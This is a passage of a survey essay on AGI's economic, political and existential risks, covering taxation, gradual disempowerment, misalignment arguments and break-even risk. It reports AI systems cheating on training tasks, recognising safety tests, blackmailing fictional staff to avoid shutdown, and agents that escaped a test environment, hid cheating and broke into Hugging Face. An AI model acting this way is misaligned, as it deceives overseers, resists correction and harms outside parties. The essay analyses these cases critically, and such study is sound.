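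The economist Tom Holden, whom thezvi cites, would tax consumption instead. Trammell and Patel agree that a flat consumption tax need not discourage saving, but it would leave ownership, and the power that comes with it, just as concentrated. The tax could pay for the transfer in the example, but a few families could still own most of the economy. Taxes on land and minerals also do little harm to growth, but they can't raise more than those resources earn.

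Past attempts to tax mobile wealth are discouraging. Twelve OECD members had a yearly tax on net wealth in 1990, but only four did in 2017. In 2021 more than 130 governments agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, but in 2025 the G7 agreed to exempt American multinationals from much of it. Full automation would make capital even easier to move, because a robot factory doesn't need a skilled workforce nearby and fast-growing investors can shift their new investment within a year.

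A tax on computing, which no country appears to have tried, would be easier to collect at first, since large data centres are hard to hide. But it would raise the price of AI doctors and tutors, and companies could build their next data centres elsewhere.

### The windfall clause

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, then at the University of Oxford, proposed a "windfall clause," a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous future profits. The share rises as a company's profits grow relative to world output. In their illustrative version, a company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of any profits above 10 percent.

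World output is about $110 trillion a year. A company that made $2.2 trillion in profit would owe about $10 billion on the lower band and $220 billion on profit above $1.1 trillion. The total is slightly more than rich countries gave in official aid in 2024. Unlike a national tax, the money could go to people in any country. Making the promise early also has a low expected cost, because such profits still seem unlikely.

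A company that promised to share its profits from AGI would be tempted to break the promise once the profits arrived. OpenAI made a similar promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money and said that anything above the cap would go to its non-profit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the caps with ordinary shares and gave the non-profit a stake of about 26 percent.

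## Would people lose power and purpose?

Redistribution could replace people's lost wages, but not the bargaining power that came with working or the feeling of being useful.

### Losing power without a revolt

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control to AI even if no AI system ever rebelled. Fears about losing control usually involve a system that deceives people and seizes power.

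Kulveit and colleagues begin with two reasons institutions serve people. People deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also depend on people, which the researchers think matters more. A government that relies on taxes has a reason to educate future taxpayers, and one that needs a willing army has a reason to give soldiers the vote. Companies have to pay their workers, who then have money to spend, so other companies make what those workers want.

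| Institution | What it has needed from people | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Work and spending | AI workers, and purchases by AI-run companies |
| State | Taxes, soldiers and officials | Taxes on AI profits, drones, and AI administrators |
| Culture | People to invent ideas and pass them on | AI systems that make and spread content |

Once machines supply these things more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike achieves nothing if the company can run without the strikers. Competition makes this shift hard to resist, because a company whose managers check every decision may lose customers to one that lets AI decide in seconds. Governments face the same pressure from rival governments, so people can lose influence without anyone intending it.

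Soldiers and police can limit a government's power by refusing orders. In August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A government that relied on obedient drones instead would not face that risk.

Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a mild early example. In 2023 it sometimes turned into a moody, hostile character called Sydney. Users posted the conversations online, where they became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in other companies' models.

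Kulveit and colleagues argue that a failing economy could damage the government that might otherwise correct it, since companies made rich by AI can lobby governments. Redistribution has a drawback too. If a government pays everyone's income out of AI profits, it no longer depends on the citizens who rely on it.

People could end up rich but decide very little or, worse, AI-run companies could outbid them for land and energy until they can't afford necessities. Even the milder outcome could count as an existential catastrophe if it were permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 to 1, but counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people also have no realistic way to regain it. Permanence is the hardest part of the argument to establish. Kulveit and colleagues show why the pressure to serve people would weaken, but not that it would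 weaken so much that people could never regain their influence.

### States that live on oil

Some governments, called "rentier states", get much of their money from oil or minerals rather than from their citizens' work. They gain little by building schools, because educated citizens add little to their revenue. In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect that in a world with AGI, governments and companies that live on income from AI will similarly lose their reasons to invest in people. They think the effect would be stronger than with oil, since oil runs out and oil states still need human soldiers and officials.

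They suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022 taxes on companies made up 11.5 percent of revenue in the average OECD country. Oil provides about 30 percent of the Norwegian government's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's.

Oil states have treated their people very differently. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and both had autocratic rulers. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed very poor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, is therefore misleading when it lists Oman among states where most citizens live in abject poverty.

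The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute the difference to the threat of revolt, which gave rulers such as Oman's a reason to win support by providing public services. Drago and Laine accept this but doubt that the threat would work after AGI, when governments could use AI surveillance to spot a revolt early and drones to defeat it.

Norway is the best counterexample. It was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil. *Oil Wealth Dissatisfaction and Political Trust in Norway* (Listhaug, 2005) describes how the state took a large part in production and set taxes that guaranteed it a large share of the income. Norwegians now have some of the world's best public services and a huge public fund.

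Norway is not a complete exception, either. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, found that natural resources lowered national income where institutions made it easy to grab wealth, and raised it where they rewarded production. Torvik (2009), in *Why do some resource-abundant countries succeed while others do not?*, adds Botswana to the successes. These studies concern economic growth. Drago and Laine cite a study of politics by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

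So the comparison with oil is a serious warning for dictatorships and weak democracies, but gives much less reason to expect strong democracies to abandon their citizens. It can't settle the matter, because even Norway has always needed its people. About 70 percent of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil, and it conscripts both men and women. No country has yet tested whether a democracy would last if its government needed neither workers nor soldiers.

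### Owners, voters and AI delegates

The law would favor people at first. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes that AI agents act through corporations with human owners. An owner would have little reason to let an AI system spend the company's money on the AI's own aims, and governments could tax the company's assets and redistribute them. This would make it harder for AI systems to accumulate their own property. But owners who can't follow what their company does may still approve whatever the AI recommends, and most people already own very little.

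Voting is a better protection. Most retired people don't work or fight, yet democratic governments rarely dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. This shows that people can keep political power after their work is no longer needed. But a vote works only if officials and security forces accept the result. If AI systems took over those jobs, democracy would depend on those systems obeying the law rather than whoever was in office.

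AI could also defend its users' interests. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents that knew people's preferences could represent them in public debates and lawmaking they have no time to follow. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar delegates. A good delegate could warn people that they were losing influence and help them organise while they still had some, which addresses the worry that nobody would notice in time. But a delegate can't give people bargaining power, so if they had no votes, money or rights, even a skilled one could only appeal for mercy on their behalf.

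Governments also help people they don't need. After banning its own slave trade in 1807, Britain used its navy for decades to suppress other countries' slave trade, on behalf of Africans who had no vote in Britain. The political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign cost nearly 2 percent of national income a year for 60 years. This is strong evidence that moral concern can outweigh profit. But Britain could afford the campaign partly because it was the leading naval power, and a government that feared falling behind its rivals might be less generous.

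Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks Kulveit and colleagues leave out resistance and describe only feedback that makes matters worse. He expects political movements and possibly major conflict, perhaps before AGI arrives. Acemoglu, in *Pope Leo could’ve gone further in his encyclical on AI*, likewise argues that the effects of technology are "matters of choice, not fate". There are already signs of resistance, since a recent American poll found more hostility to building data centres than nuclear power plants. Kulveit and colleagues do expect some people to resist, but think competitors will displace them.

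People might also give up control willingly. In *Will AI deny us agency?*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) fears that people will gradually hand over their thinking for convenience, until they are so bad at governing themselves that rule by machines seems sensible. Teslo cites an eight-week study of 180 university students. Those with the most freedom to use AI wrote the best essays while they had it, but did worse than students with restricted use when they later had to write without it. The study can't show that a society would lose its ability to govern itself, but it does suggest how that loss could start.

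These objections suggest that voters could avoid a permanent loss of power by acting early. *Position* likewise argues that governments should adopt taxes before they lose the incentive to do so. The objections are much less reassuring for people who already live under governments they can't remove.

### Cures and agency

Supporters of AI often answer public hostility by promising to cure cancer, a response that Teslo (2026) argues in *Curing cancer won't redeem AI* misunderstands what people fear. In an Anthropic survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, 64 percent worried that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. Teslo argues that work gives people status, belonging and some control over their lives as well as income. In another poll, Americans strongly preferred a response to AI that created well-paid jobs over one that paid people directly. Teslo, who trained in biology,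 considers curing disease a noble aim but not worth a permanent loss of standing for most of humanity.

The polls only partly support Teslo. Someone might prefer a job to a government payment because they value work, or because they don't trust the government to keep paying. Cancer also kills more than 600,000 Americans a year, which ends whatever agency they had. Teslo is right that a cure would not give anyone a purpose or a vote, but it would need to do so only if it came with a loss of standing, and she leaves open whether it would.

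### When nothing needs doing

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* assumes that the dangers have passed, technology has advanced about as far as it can, and people share the benefits fairly. He then asks what anyone would do all day.

He distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In "shallow redundancy", machines do all the paid work, but people still have useful things to do, such as looking after their children, keeping fit or learning a language. In "deep redundancy", people could still do these things, but they would no longer need to do most of them to get the result. A pill could keep them as fit as exercise does, a machine could put a language directly into their brains, and a robot might be a better parent than they are.

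AGI could bring shallow redundancy fairly soon if it came with capable robots. Deep redundancy requires much more, including the ability to rewrite brains safely, so most of Bostrom's puzzle would arise later.

He offers five answers, and the simplest is pleasure. The same technology could make people feel delighted and never bored, and he thinks philosophers dismiss that possibility too easily. People could also fill their lives with rich experiences, such as beauty and understanding. They could do things for their own sake, the way people now sing in the shower.

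His fourth answer is artificial purpose. A marathon runner could reach the finish line by taxi, but has adopted a goal that rules taxis out. Such a goal gives people real reasons to train, plan and cooperate. Chess suggests that people can keep pursuing goals like this after machines outperform them. A computer beat the world champion in 1997, and the website Chess.com now has more than 200 million registered members, though most of them never depended on chess to feel useful.

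The fifth answer is that people's ties to one another create tasks that no machine can do. If a grandmother wants her grandson to visit, a robot sent in his place won't satisfy her. People can also keep promises, continue traditions and honour their dead. This seems the best answer to people's fear that nobody will need them, because only particular people can meet these needs. It offers less to someone who is lonely, or whose friends come to prefer AI companions.

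### Life without work

The most discouraging evidence comes from unemployment. The textile factory that supported the Austrian village of Marienthal closed around 1930. Marie Jahoda and her colleagues found that borrowing from the workers' library fell by about half over two years, even though the library had stopped charging and people had far more time to read. Clubs also lost members. But the villagers were very poor, so the study can't show how they would have lived if they had had money as well as time.

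In a German study, Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb followed unemployed people as they reached retirement. Their satisfaction with life rose although their days had changed little, probably because society expects a person of 50 to work but not a pensioner. If so, part of the misery of unemployment comes from failing at something others manage, and that part might fade if nobody had a job.

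People are, on average, about as satisfied with their lives after retiring as before. But Susann Rohwedder and Robert Willis compared the United States, England and 11 other European countries, and concluded that early retirement worsened people's memory in their early sixties. Retired people are also a poor guide to a world without work, because they have careers to look back on and often chose when to stop, whereas a 20-year-old who would never be needed would have neither advantage.

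Too much leisure may also be bad for people who have enough money. Marissa Sharif and colleagues analysed time diaries from more than 21,000 Americans and found that well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and fell after about five hours. In follow-up experiments, people who imagined having a lot of free time expected to feel better if they spent it on something productive. The diaries can't prove that free time caused the decline in well-being, and people with a free afternoon today often have nobody to share it with because other people are at work.

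### Mathematicians after the October proofs

Mathematicians are already facing a version of Bostrom's question. After OpenAI released its hundreds of manuscripts in October 2026, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a leading French mathematician, said they had "annihilated" his field of research. Klainerman reports that the releases demoralised young researchers in particular, some of whom now doubt they have a future in mathematics. Part of that is worry about careers, but established professors with secure salaries were shaken too, which supports Teslo's view that income is not the whole problem.

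Klainerman thinks the despair comes from a mistake about what mathematics is for. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, and they may not learn that from a proof that a machine finds by checking countless cases. His subject, the stability of black holes, now has a complete proof of more than 2,000 pages, and he can think of no more important goal than finding a shorter one that reveals the main ideas. He would be glad to let AI finish technical proofs so that he could spend more time looking for concepts.

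This is a good answer only as long as AI can't find the concepts too, and mathematicians disagree about whether it can. It also suits a senior researcher better than a beginner. Klainerman himself notes that doctoral students learn by extending other people's results, and that they can now ask AI to do much of this.

His colleague Gregory Conti fears that AI will take away people's reasons to strive. Klainerman replies that each solved problem can lead to new questions, and that cheap robots could give ordinary people the kind of help that only aristocrats once had, leaving more time for family, friendship, learning and public service. He admits that leisure doesn't guarantee a meaningful life, but says that economic necessity doesn't either. However, aristocrats also had estates to run and often seats in Parliament, so their lives offer little evidence of how people would fare with leisure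 but no power.

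## How could AGI destroy humanity?

People who fear an existential catastrophe from AGI usually have one of three routes in mind. An AI system might take power because it pursues goals nobody intended. Someone might use an obedient system to kill huge numbers of people, most plausibly with an engineered disease. Competition over AGI might also lead to war, or push companies and governments to use systems they know are unsafe. (Kulveit and colleagues describe a gradual loss of human power that requires no attack.) Each route requires several things to go wrong in sequence, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* stresses that evidence for one step is not evidence for the whole chain.

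### Misaligned AI

The best-known argument about misaligned AI comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets it out as six claims about the years to 2070:

1. Companies will be able to build, at an affordable cost, powerful AI systems that plan and act on their own.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Systems with the intended goals will be much harder to build than systems with unintended goals that still look attractive to use.
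4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
5. This will continue until humanity as a whole has lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

The first two claims look more likely to be true than they did when Carlsmith wrote them in 2021, since companies now sell AI agents that work unaided for hours. Most of the dispute is about whether such systems will have badly wrong goals and whether those goals would lead them to take power from everyone.

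Developers reward some behaviour during training, and the system adjusts until it scores well. They don't write its goals directly, so it may end up with goals they didn't intend. A "goal" here means a result that the system reliably steers towards, whether or not it feels anything.

An AI system can learn the wrong behavior because its designers chose the wrong reward. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a program for having as few dry tomato plants in view as possible, and it learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them. Even with the right reward, a system can learn to pursue something that only coincided with the reward in training. One agent learned to open chests with keys, but it also learned to collect keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it gathered them and ignored the chests.

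Both the faults that training gives an AI system and the fixes for them can be hard to predict. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes what happened when Anthropic told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, then became destructive in other ways too, as if it had concluded that it was a "bad person". Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude that it should cheat whenever it could because this would help the researchers understand their training tasks.

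The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that certain means are useful for almost any end. Bostrom argues that very different AI systems would probably all pursue such means, including resources and staying switched on. Suppose an AI system can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and N others if it keeps running. If its goal is random, so that each outcome is equally likely to be the one it ranks highest, then:

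P(staying on is best for its goal) = N / (N + 1)

The probability is 75 percent with three available outcomes and 99 percent with 99 outcomes. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general result of this kind for agents that always choose the best available action.

People can usually fix faulty software once they notice the fault. But a capable system with the wrong goal would achieve less of that goal if people corrected it, so it would have a reason to behave well until they could no longer correct it. Amodei reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some safety tests as tests. When Anthropic's researchers altered a model internally so that it treated a test as real, it behaved worse. An off switch may not help much if a system runs in many places, if people depend on it too heavily to turn it off, or if they don't realise anything is wrong.

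### Near certainty or a real risk

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think a superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that present methods can't give a superintelligence the goals its makers want. They compare training with evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes but produced people who enjoy artificial sweeteners and use contraception. They expect a superintelligence to end up with similarly odd preferences, and keeping humans alive would almost never be the best way to satisfy them. It would use up the resources people need and would win any conflict. Nobody would survive to correct the mistake, as engineers normally do after a failure.

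*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces this reasoning to Good and Bostrom and disputes it, though it predates the incidents of 2026. The comparison with evolution is a good reason to expect surprises, but it doesn't make disaster nearly certain. Developers can test a model, look inside it and retrain it, whereas evolution could not examine a brain or change course partway. Evolution also partly succeeded, since most people still want children.

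Amodei thinks the pessimists mistake a vague argument about incentives for proof. They assume that an AI system would relentlessly pursue one narrow goal. In practice, he writes, models pick up many humanlike characters from the text they learn from, and later training brings out some more than others. This worries him too, because a model might imitate the rebellious machines in science fiction, decide that humanity deserves to die for how it treats animals, or develop something like paranoia. He argues only that some strange behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and could endanger everyone as models become more capable. He calls misalignment "a real risk" but thinks humanity's odds are good if people act decisively and carefully.

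Amodei argues that AI systems could all fail together, because companies use similar training methods and may build many systems from a few base models. This weakens the hope some people have that well-behaved systems would keep the bad ones in check. If ten systems each had a 10 percent chance of a dangerous flaw, the chance that all ten had one would be one in ten billion if the flaws were independent, but one in ten if all ten inherited them from the same base model.

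Amodei sells AI systems, so it suits him to believe that the risk is serious but manageable. His account is still easier to defend than Yudkowsky and Soares's because it doesn't require every safeguard to fail.

### Would AI systems seek that much power?

Thorstad accepts that power is useful for many goals, but denies that this makes a takeover likely. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument for catastrophe requires that AI systems would pursue power so far that all of humanity permanently lost it. Thorstad finds that neither the informal arguments nor theorems like Turner's show this.

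The formula above has the same weakness. Developers don't pick goals at random, and an AI could stay switched on without taking over the world. Turner has since warned against applying his theorem to real systems, because it describes perfectly optimal agents rather than trained ones. Another philosopher, J. Dmitri Gallow, found that rational agents with random desires would tend to keep their options open and protect their existing desires, but he found no general tendency to acquire resources.

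Nathaniel Sharadin argues that extreme power may be no more useful than a moderate amount, and that seeking it has serious downsides. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) reply that the downsides would be small for a system far more capable than its opponents, and that the benefit would be large if its goal had no natural end. "Maximise pleasure" and "increase the company's profits" are goals of this kind, unlike "have fun tonight", which someone can finish. Their reply seems right for open-ended goals, so it matters a great deal whether developers can avoid creating systems that have them.

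Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would misunderstand people as badly as the tomato program did. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, imagined a superintelligence that was told to cure cancer quickly and gave everyone tumours to test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do that, and it said no and gave the right moral reasons. But a model can answer a moral question correctly and still behave badly. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down, and models from other companies often did the same. Critics call such experiments entrapment. Amodei replies that ordinary training may contain similar traps that researchers will notice only afterwards.

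Another objection is that AGI might have no overall goal, only habits that different situations trigger. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer that a system that can't plan would hardly count as AGI, and that one that can plan could work out that power is useful. They still describe the case for takeover as credible but not established.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks people confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. He argues that humans compete for status because they evolved as social animals, but a machine would have no drive to preserve itself unless someone built one in. He expects engineers to make AI safe by gradual improvement, as they did with jet engines, and doubts that language models will lead to human-level intelligence. Russell replies that a robot sent to fetch coffee can't fetch it if someone switches it off, so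 it has a reason to stay on even without a survival instinct. LeCun would add guardrails that override the errand. His approach depends on developers making those guardrails reliable and on people surviving the failures that engineers learn from.

The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects that much of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument makes sense only if machines really come to want things. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the chess program Stockfish beats people whether or not anyone says it "wants" to win. This example is only half convincing, because Stockfish's calculations cover nothing outside the board, so it has never tried to stop anyone from closing it. But an AI agent working on a company's computers may have to take account of the people who could interrupt its plans.

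### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay, that even if an AI system sought power, gaining it would be much harder than most warnings assume. They class AI with electricity, the car and the internet, as Thompson (2026) explains in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. They expect its effects to unfold over decades.

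"AI as Normal Technology" distinguishes intelligence from power, arguing that people dominate other species largely because of the tools they have accumulated, and that AI will be another such tool. A company would not put an AI system in charge of something important until the system had proved reliable in smaller jobs, so one that took its instructions to absurd extremes would never be put in charge of a power grid. People can also limit what a system has access to and monitor what it does, as they do with other dangerous machines. According to a course page from Aalborg University, a country can rely more on adapting its existing rules if AI is a normal technology, but may need entirely new institutions if it isn't.

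This is a good argument against a sudden takeover by an obviously faulty system, but a weaker one against a system that behaves well until it has power, because small jobs would not reveal the problem. Slow adoption also offers the least protection inside AI companies, which use their own models long before hospitals or power stations do. *AI is Not Normal Technology* suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, which may be so but has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

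Hattiangadi and colleagues call claims of an imminent apocalypse "spurious" for a different reason: nobody knows how to build AGI. They were responding to a 2026 paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, who predict that AI will fully automate AI research by 2028. Hattiangadi and colleagues point out that progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or a discovery about the mind that nobody has made yet. They also ask why we should expect today's machines to work out how to build machines cleverer than people when people don't know how.

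One answer to this objection is that developers train AI systems without fully understanding how they work, so they may not need a theory of intelligence to produce more of it. The objection is still a good reason to distrust any particular date. It can't support Hattiangadi and colleagues' further claim that the risk is "minuscule", because people who don't know how AGI will come about can't be confident that it won't come soon. A catastrophe would also be just as bad in 2050 as in 2029.

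In *'When You Say AI Is Going To End Humanity...'* (Warrier, 2026), Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the data science and AI department at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, says that a long series of decisions lies between AI and extinction, and that people still control many of them. He doesn't see how anyone can put a number on the risk without specifying the path. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) responds to such doubts by noting that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. The example shows that an unforeseen path can exist, but it doesn't help estimate how likely one is.

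### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in an isolated software environment found unexpected ways to communicate, worked together and reached the internet. Some of their tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents cheated and tried to hide it. The agents then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the attack without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI realised only afterwards that it was its own agents.

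Hattiangadi and colleagues blame OpenAI entirely, because it trained the models to be highly persistent, removed many safeguards and left them running for weeks with too little supervision. Hattiangadi's team calls the result "reward hacking", doing a task in a way the designers didn't intend, and says that even robot vacuum cleaners do it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes its title from the work of the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that accidents are almost inevitable in complex systems whose parts are closely linked. Ravindran says OpenAI could have turned the computers off at any point.

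The agents appear to have been trying to do well on a test, and the incident is not evidence that they wanted lasting power. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged current systems incapable of causing a loss of control. They would need to become much better at long-term planning, concealment and resisting shutdown. That judgement predates the attack, but the attack does not clearly contradict it.

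However, blaming OpenAI offers limited reassurance, because Carlsmith's argument doesn't assume that developers will be careful, and people can't use an off switch if they don't know there is anything to switch off. The agents also gained access to other people's computers while pursuing a narrow goal that didn't mention those computers, which is a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. This supports the claim that training can produce harmful behaviour nobody intended, but it provides little evidence that such behaviour would grow into a takeover.

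### Engineered pathogens

A perfectly obedient AI system could still help someone kill millions of people, for example with an engineered disease. The system would have to supply skills that now take years to learn, and the person would have to get past its safeguards and do the laboratory work successfully. The disease would then have to spread faster than doctors and governments could respond.

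Amodei worries most about biology. He argues that the world has been protected because the people able to cause a plague rarely want to. Someone with a doctorate in molecular biology usually has a good career and a lot to lose. AI could give the same ability to people who have the motive but not the skill:

expected number of attackers = people with the ability × share of them with the motive

Suppose 30,000 people have the ability to carry out an attack and one in a million of them would use it. The expected number of attackers is 0.03, so there probably isn't one. If AI gave the ability to 30 million people and the share stayed the same, the expected number would be 30. These numbers are invented, but they show how spreading the ability widely could make an unlikely attack likely, even if people became no more violent.

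The skill required has been a barrier to biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological weapons failed.

The best evidence on whether AI removes this barrier comes from a trial that the research group Active Site ran in 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do practical biology tasks with or without AI models. The tasks resembled parts of the work that worries experts, and both groups could use the internet. On the main measure, 5.2 percent of the people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

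The people with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. A later analysis put the improvement on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people in the trial completed the core set, so the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main measure. It is good evidence that mid-2025 AI models did not turn beginners into experts, but it can't show what later models would do, or how much AI would help someone who already had some training.

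Governments and companies could misuse AGI too. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a dilemma in which a misaligned AGI might take over, but an aligned one would give whoever controlled it the power to do the same. They think many current alignment methods plausibly make misuse easier, because a system that reliably does what its users want will also obey a tyrant. They argue that this trade-off isn't inevitable. A developer could train a system to refuse some orders from anyone, including its owner. But such a system might also resist its makers when they try to correct a mistake in its values.

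### Races and wars

Competition makes the other routes more likely, even if nobody wants a catastrophe. Suppose a company thinks that releasing its system now carries a 2 percent risk of disaster, and that six more months of testing would cut this to 1 percent. It also thinks that a less careful rival would use those months to get ahead, which would carry a 5 percent risk. Releasing now then looks safer. If the rival thinks the same about the first company, both will hurry, because each believes this is safer than letting the other get ahead.

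Amodei expects commercial pressure to make it increasingly hard for companies to focus on misalignment, and he worries most about the least responsible companies. In November 2026 Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned that people could lose control of AI systems that improve themselves. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, he wrote that a good outcome would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path". Meta is also on that path, which illustrates how little one executive can do alone.

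Governments might also fight over AGI. A country that is falling behind has a reason to attack first if:

chance that the rival will dominate × loss if it does > expected cost of war

This reason becomes stronger the more decisive people expect AGI to be, even if they are wrong. In 2025 Wang, Dan Hendrycks and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argued that states would be likely to sabotage a rival's bid for superintelligence. They hoped the threat would discourage anyone from racing ahead. But sabotage could also start a war if one side took it for the beginning of a larger attack.

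The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its monopoly, which gives some reason for hope. But AI could leave leaders less time to think. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was false. An automated system might have passed the warning on or acted on it. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. This promise is useful but would be hard to verify during a crisis. A government at war would also be more willing to put barely tested AI in charge of other weapons, which could make it easier for a misaligned system to take over.

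### Extinction and permanent loss of control

Killing every human would be far harder than killing most of them. People live all over the world, including on remote islands and in communities that have little contact with outsiders. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population, and Europe recovered. A study led by Lili Xia in 2022 estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine. Such a war would still leave around 3 billion people alive.

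In 2025, researchers at RAND looked for ways AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, disease or deliberate changes to the climate. They could not rule extinction out, but concluded that it would be immensely difficult to cause. An AI system would need to aim for extinction, control important physical systems, deceive people for a long time and keep itself running without human help.

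| Route | What extinction would also require | What permanent loss of control would require |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | Robots that can run industry without people, and a reason to leave nobody alive | Lasting control of the most important computers, weapons and infrastructure |
| Engineered pathogen | Deaths even in the most isolated communities | A collapse so deep that survivors could never rebuild |
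| War over AGI | Fatal effects in every country, including those far from the fighting | A victor, human or machine, that nobody could ever remove |

An AI system that depended on people to run power stations and make chips would have a strong reason to keep them alive. That protection would weaken as robots took over the work. Yudkowsky and Soares think people would then die mainly as a side effect, because the system would take the land and energy they live on. Sparing them would take only a tiny share of a superintelligence's resources, but it would do so only if its goals gave some weight to human survival.

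A misaligned system could take permanent control without finding and killing every survivor, so permanent control seems considerably more likely than extinction if such a system ever became more powerful than humanity. It might also be harder to recognise in time, because people would notice a plague within weeks but might miss a system making itself impossible to remove.

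## Are the benefits worth the risk?

Economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how much risk of human extinction would be acceptable if AGI could also save a great many lives. Their answers range from almost none to 97 percent, mostly because they make different assumptions about how long people would live and whose lives count.

### Break-even risk

Let V₀ be the value of a person's remaining life without AGI, V₁ its value with AGI if all goes well, and p the probability that AGI kills everyone. If being dead counts as zero, accepting AGI is worth (1 − p) × V₁ on average. That equals V₀ at the break-even risk:

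p* = 1 − V₀/V₁

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, put values on V₀ and V₁. American officials typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that comes to $250,000 a year, or about six times what an average American consumes in a year. If average consumption today is 1 unit, a year of life is therefore worth 6. At a different level of consumption, c, it is worth:

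u(c) = ū + c^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or ū + ln c if γ = 1

The curvature, γ, sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and ū is a constant chosen so that u(1) is 6. Suppose AGI raised everyone's income tenfold at once and changed nothing else.

| Curvature (γ) | Value of a year today | Value with ten times the income | Break-even risk | Break-even risk with unlimited income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
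| 1 (logarithmic) | 6 | 8.30 | 28% | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 6.90 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 6 | 6.495 | 8% | 8% |

If AGI left incomes alone but doubled everyone's remaining years, V₁ would be twice V₀ and the break-even risk would be 50 percent, whatever the curvature. A second 40 years can be as good as the first, but people spend extra money on things they want less, because they have already bought what they want most. In slides for the Public Affairs Council, Jones remarked that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen TV. Longer life also offsets the danger directly, since a person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which are also what an AI catastrophe would take away.

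Jones's own thresholds for income alone are mostly lower than those in the table because he assumes that incomes would grow 2 percent a year without AGI and that AGI's gains would build up over time.

| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth a year | 10% growth and half the death rate | Unlimited income at once | Unlimited income and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
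| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

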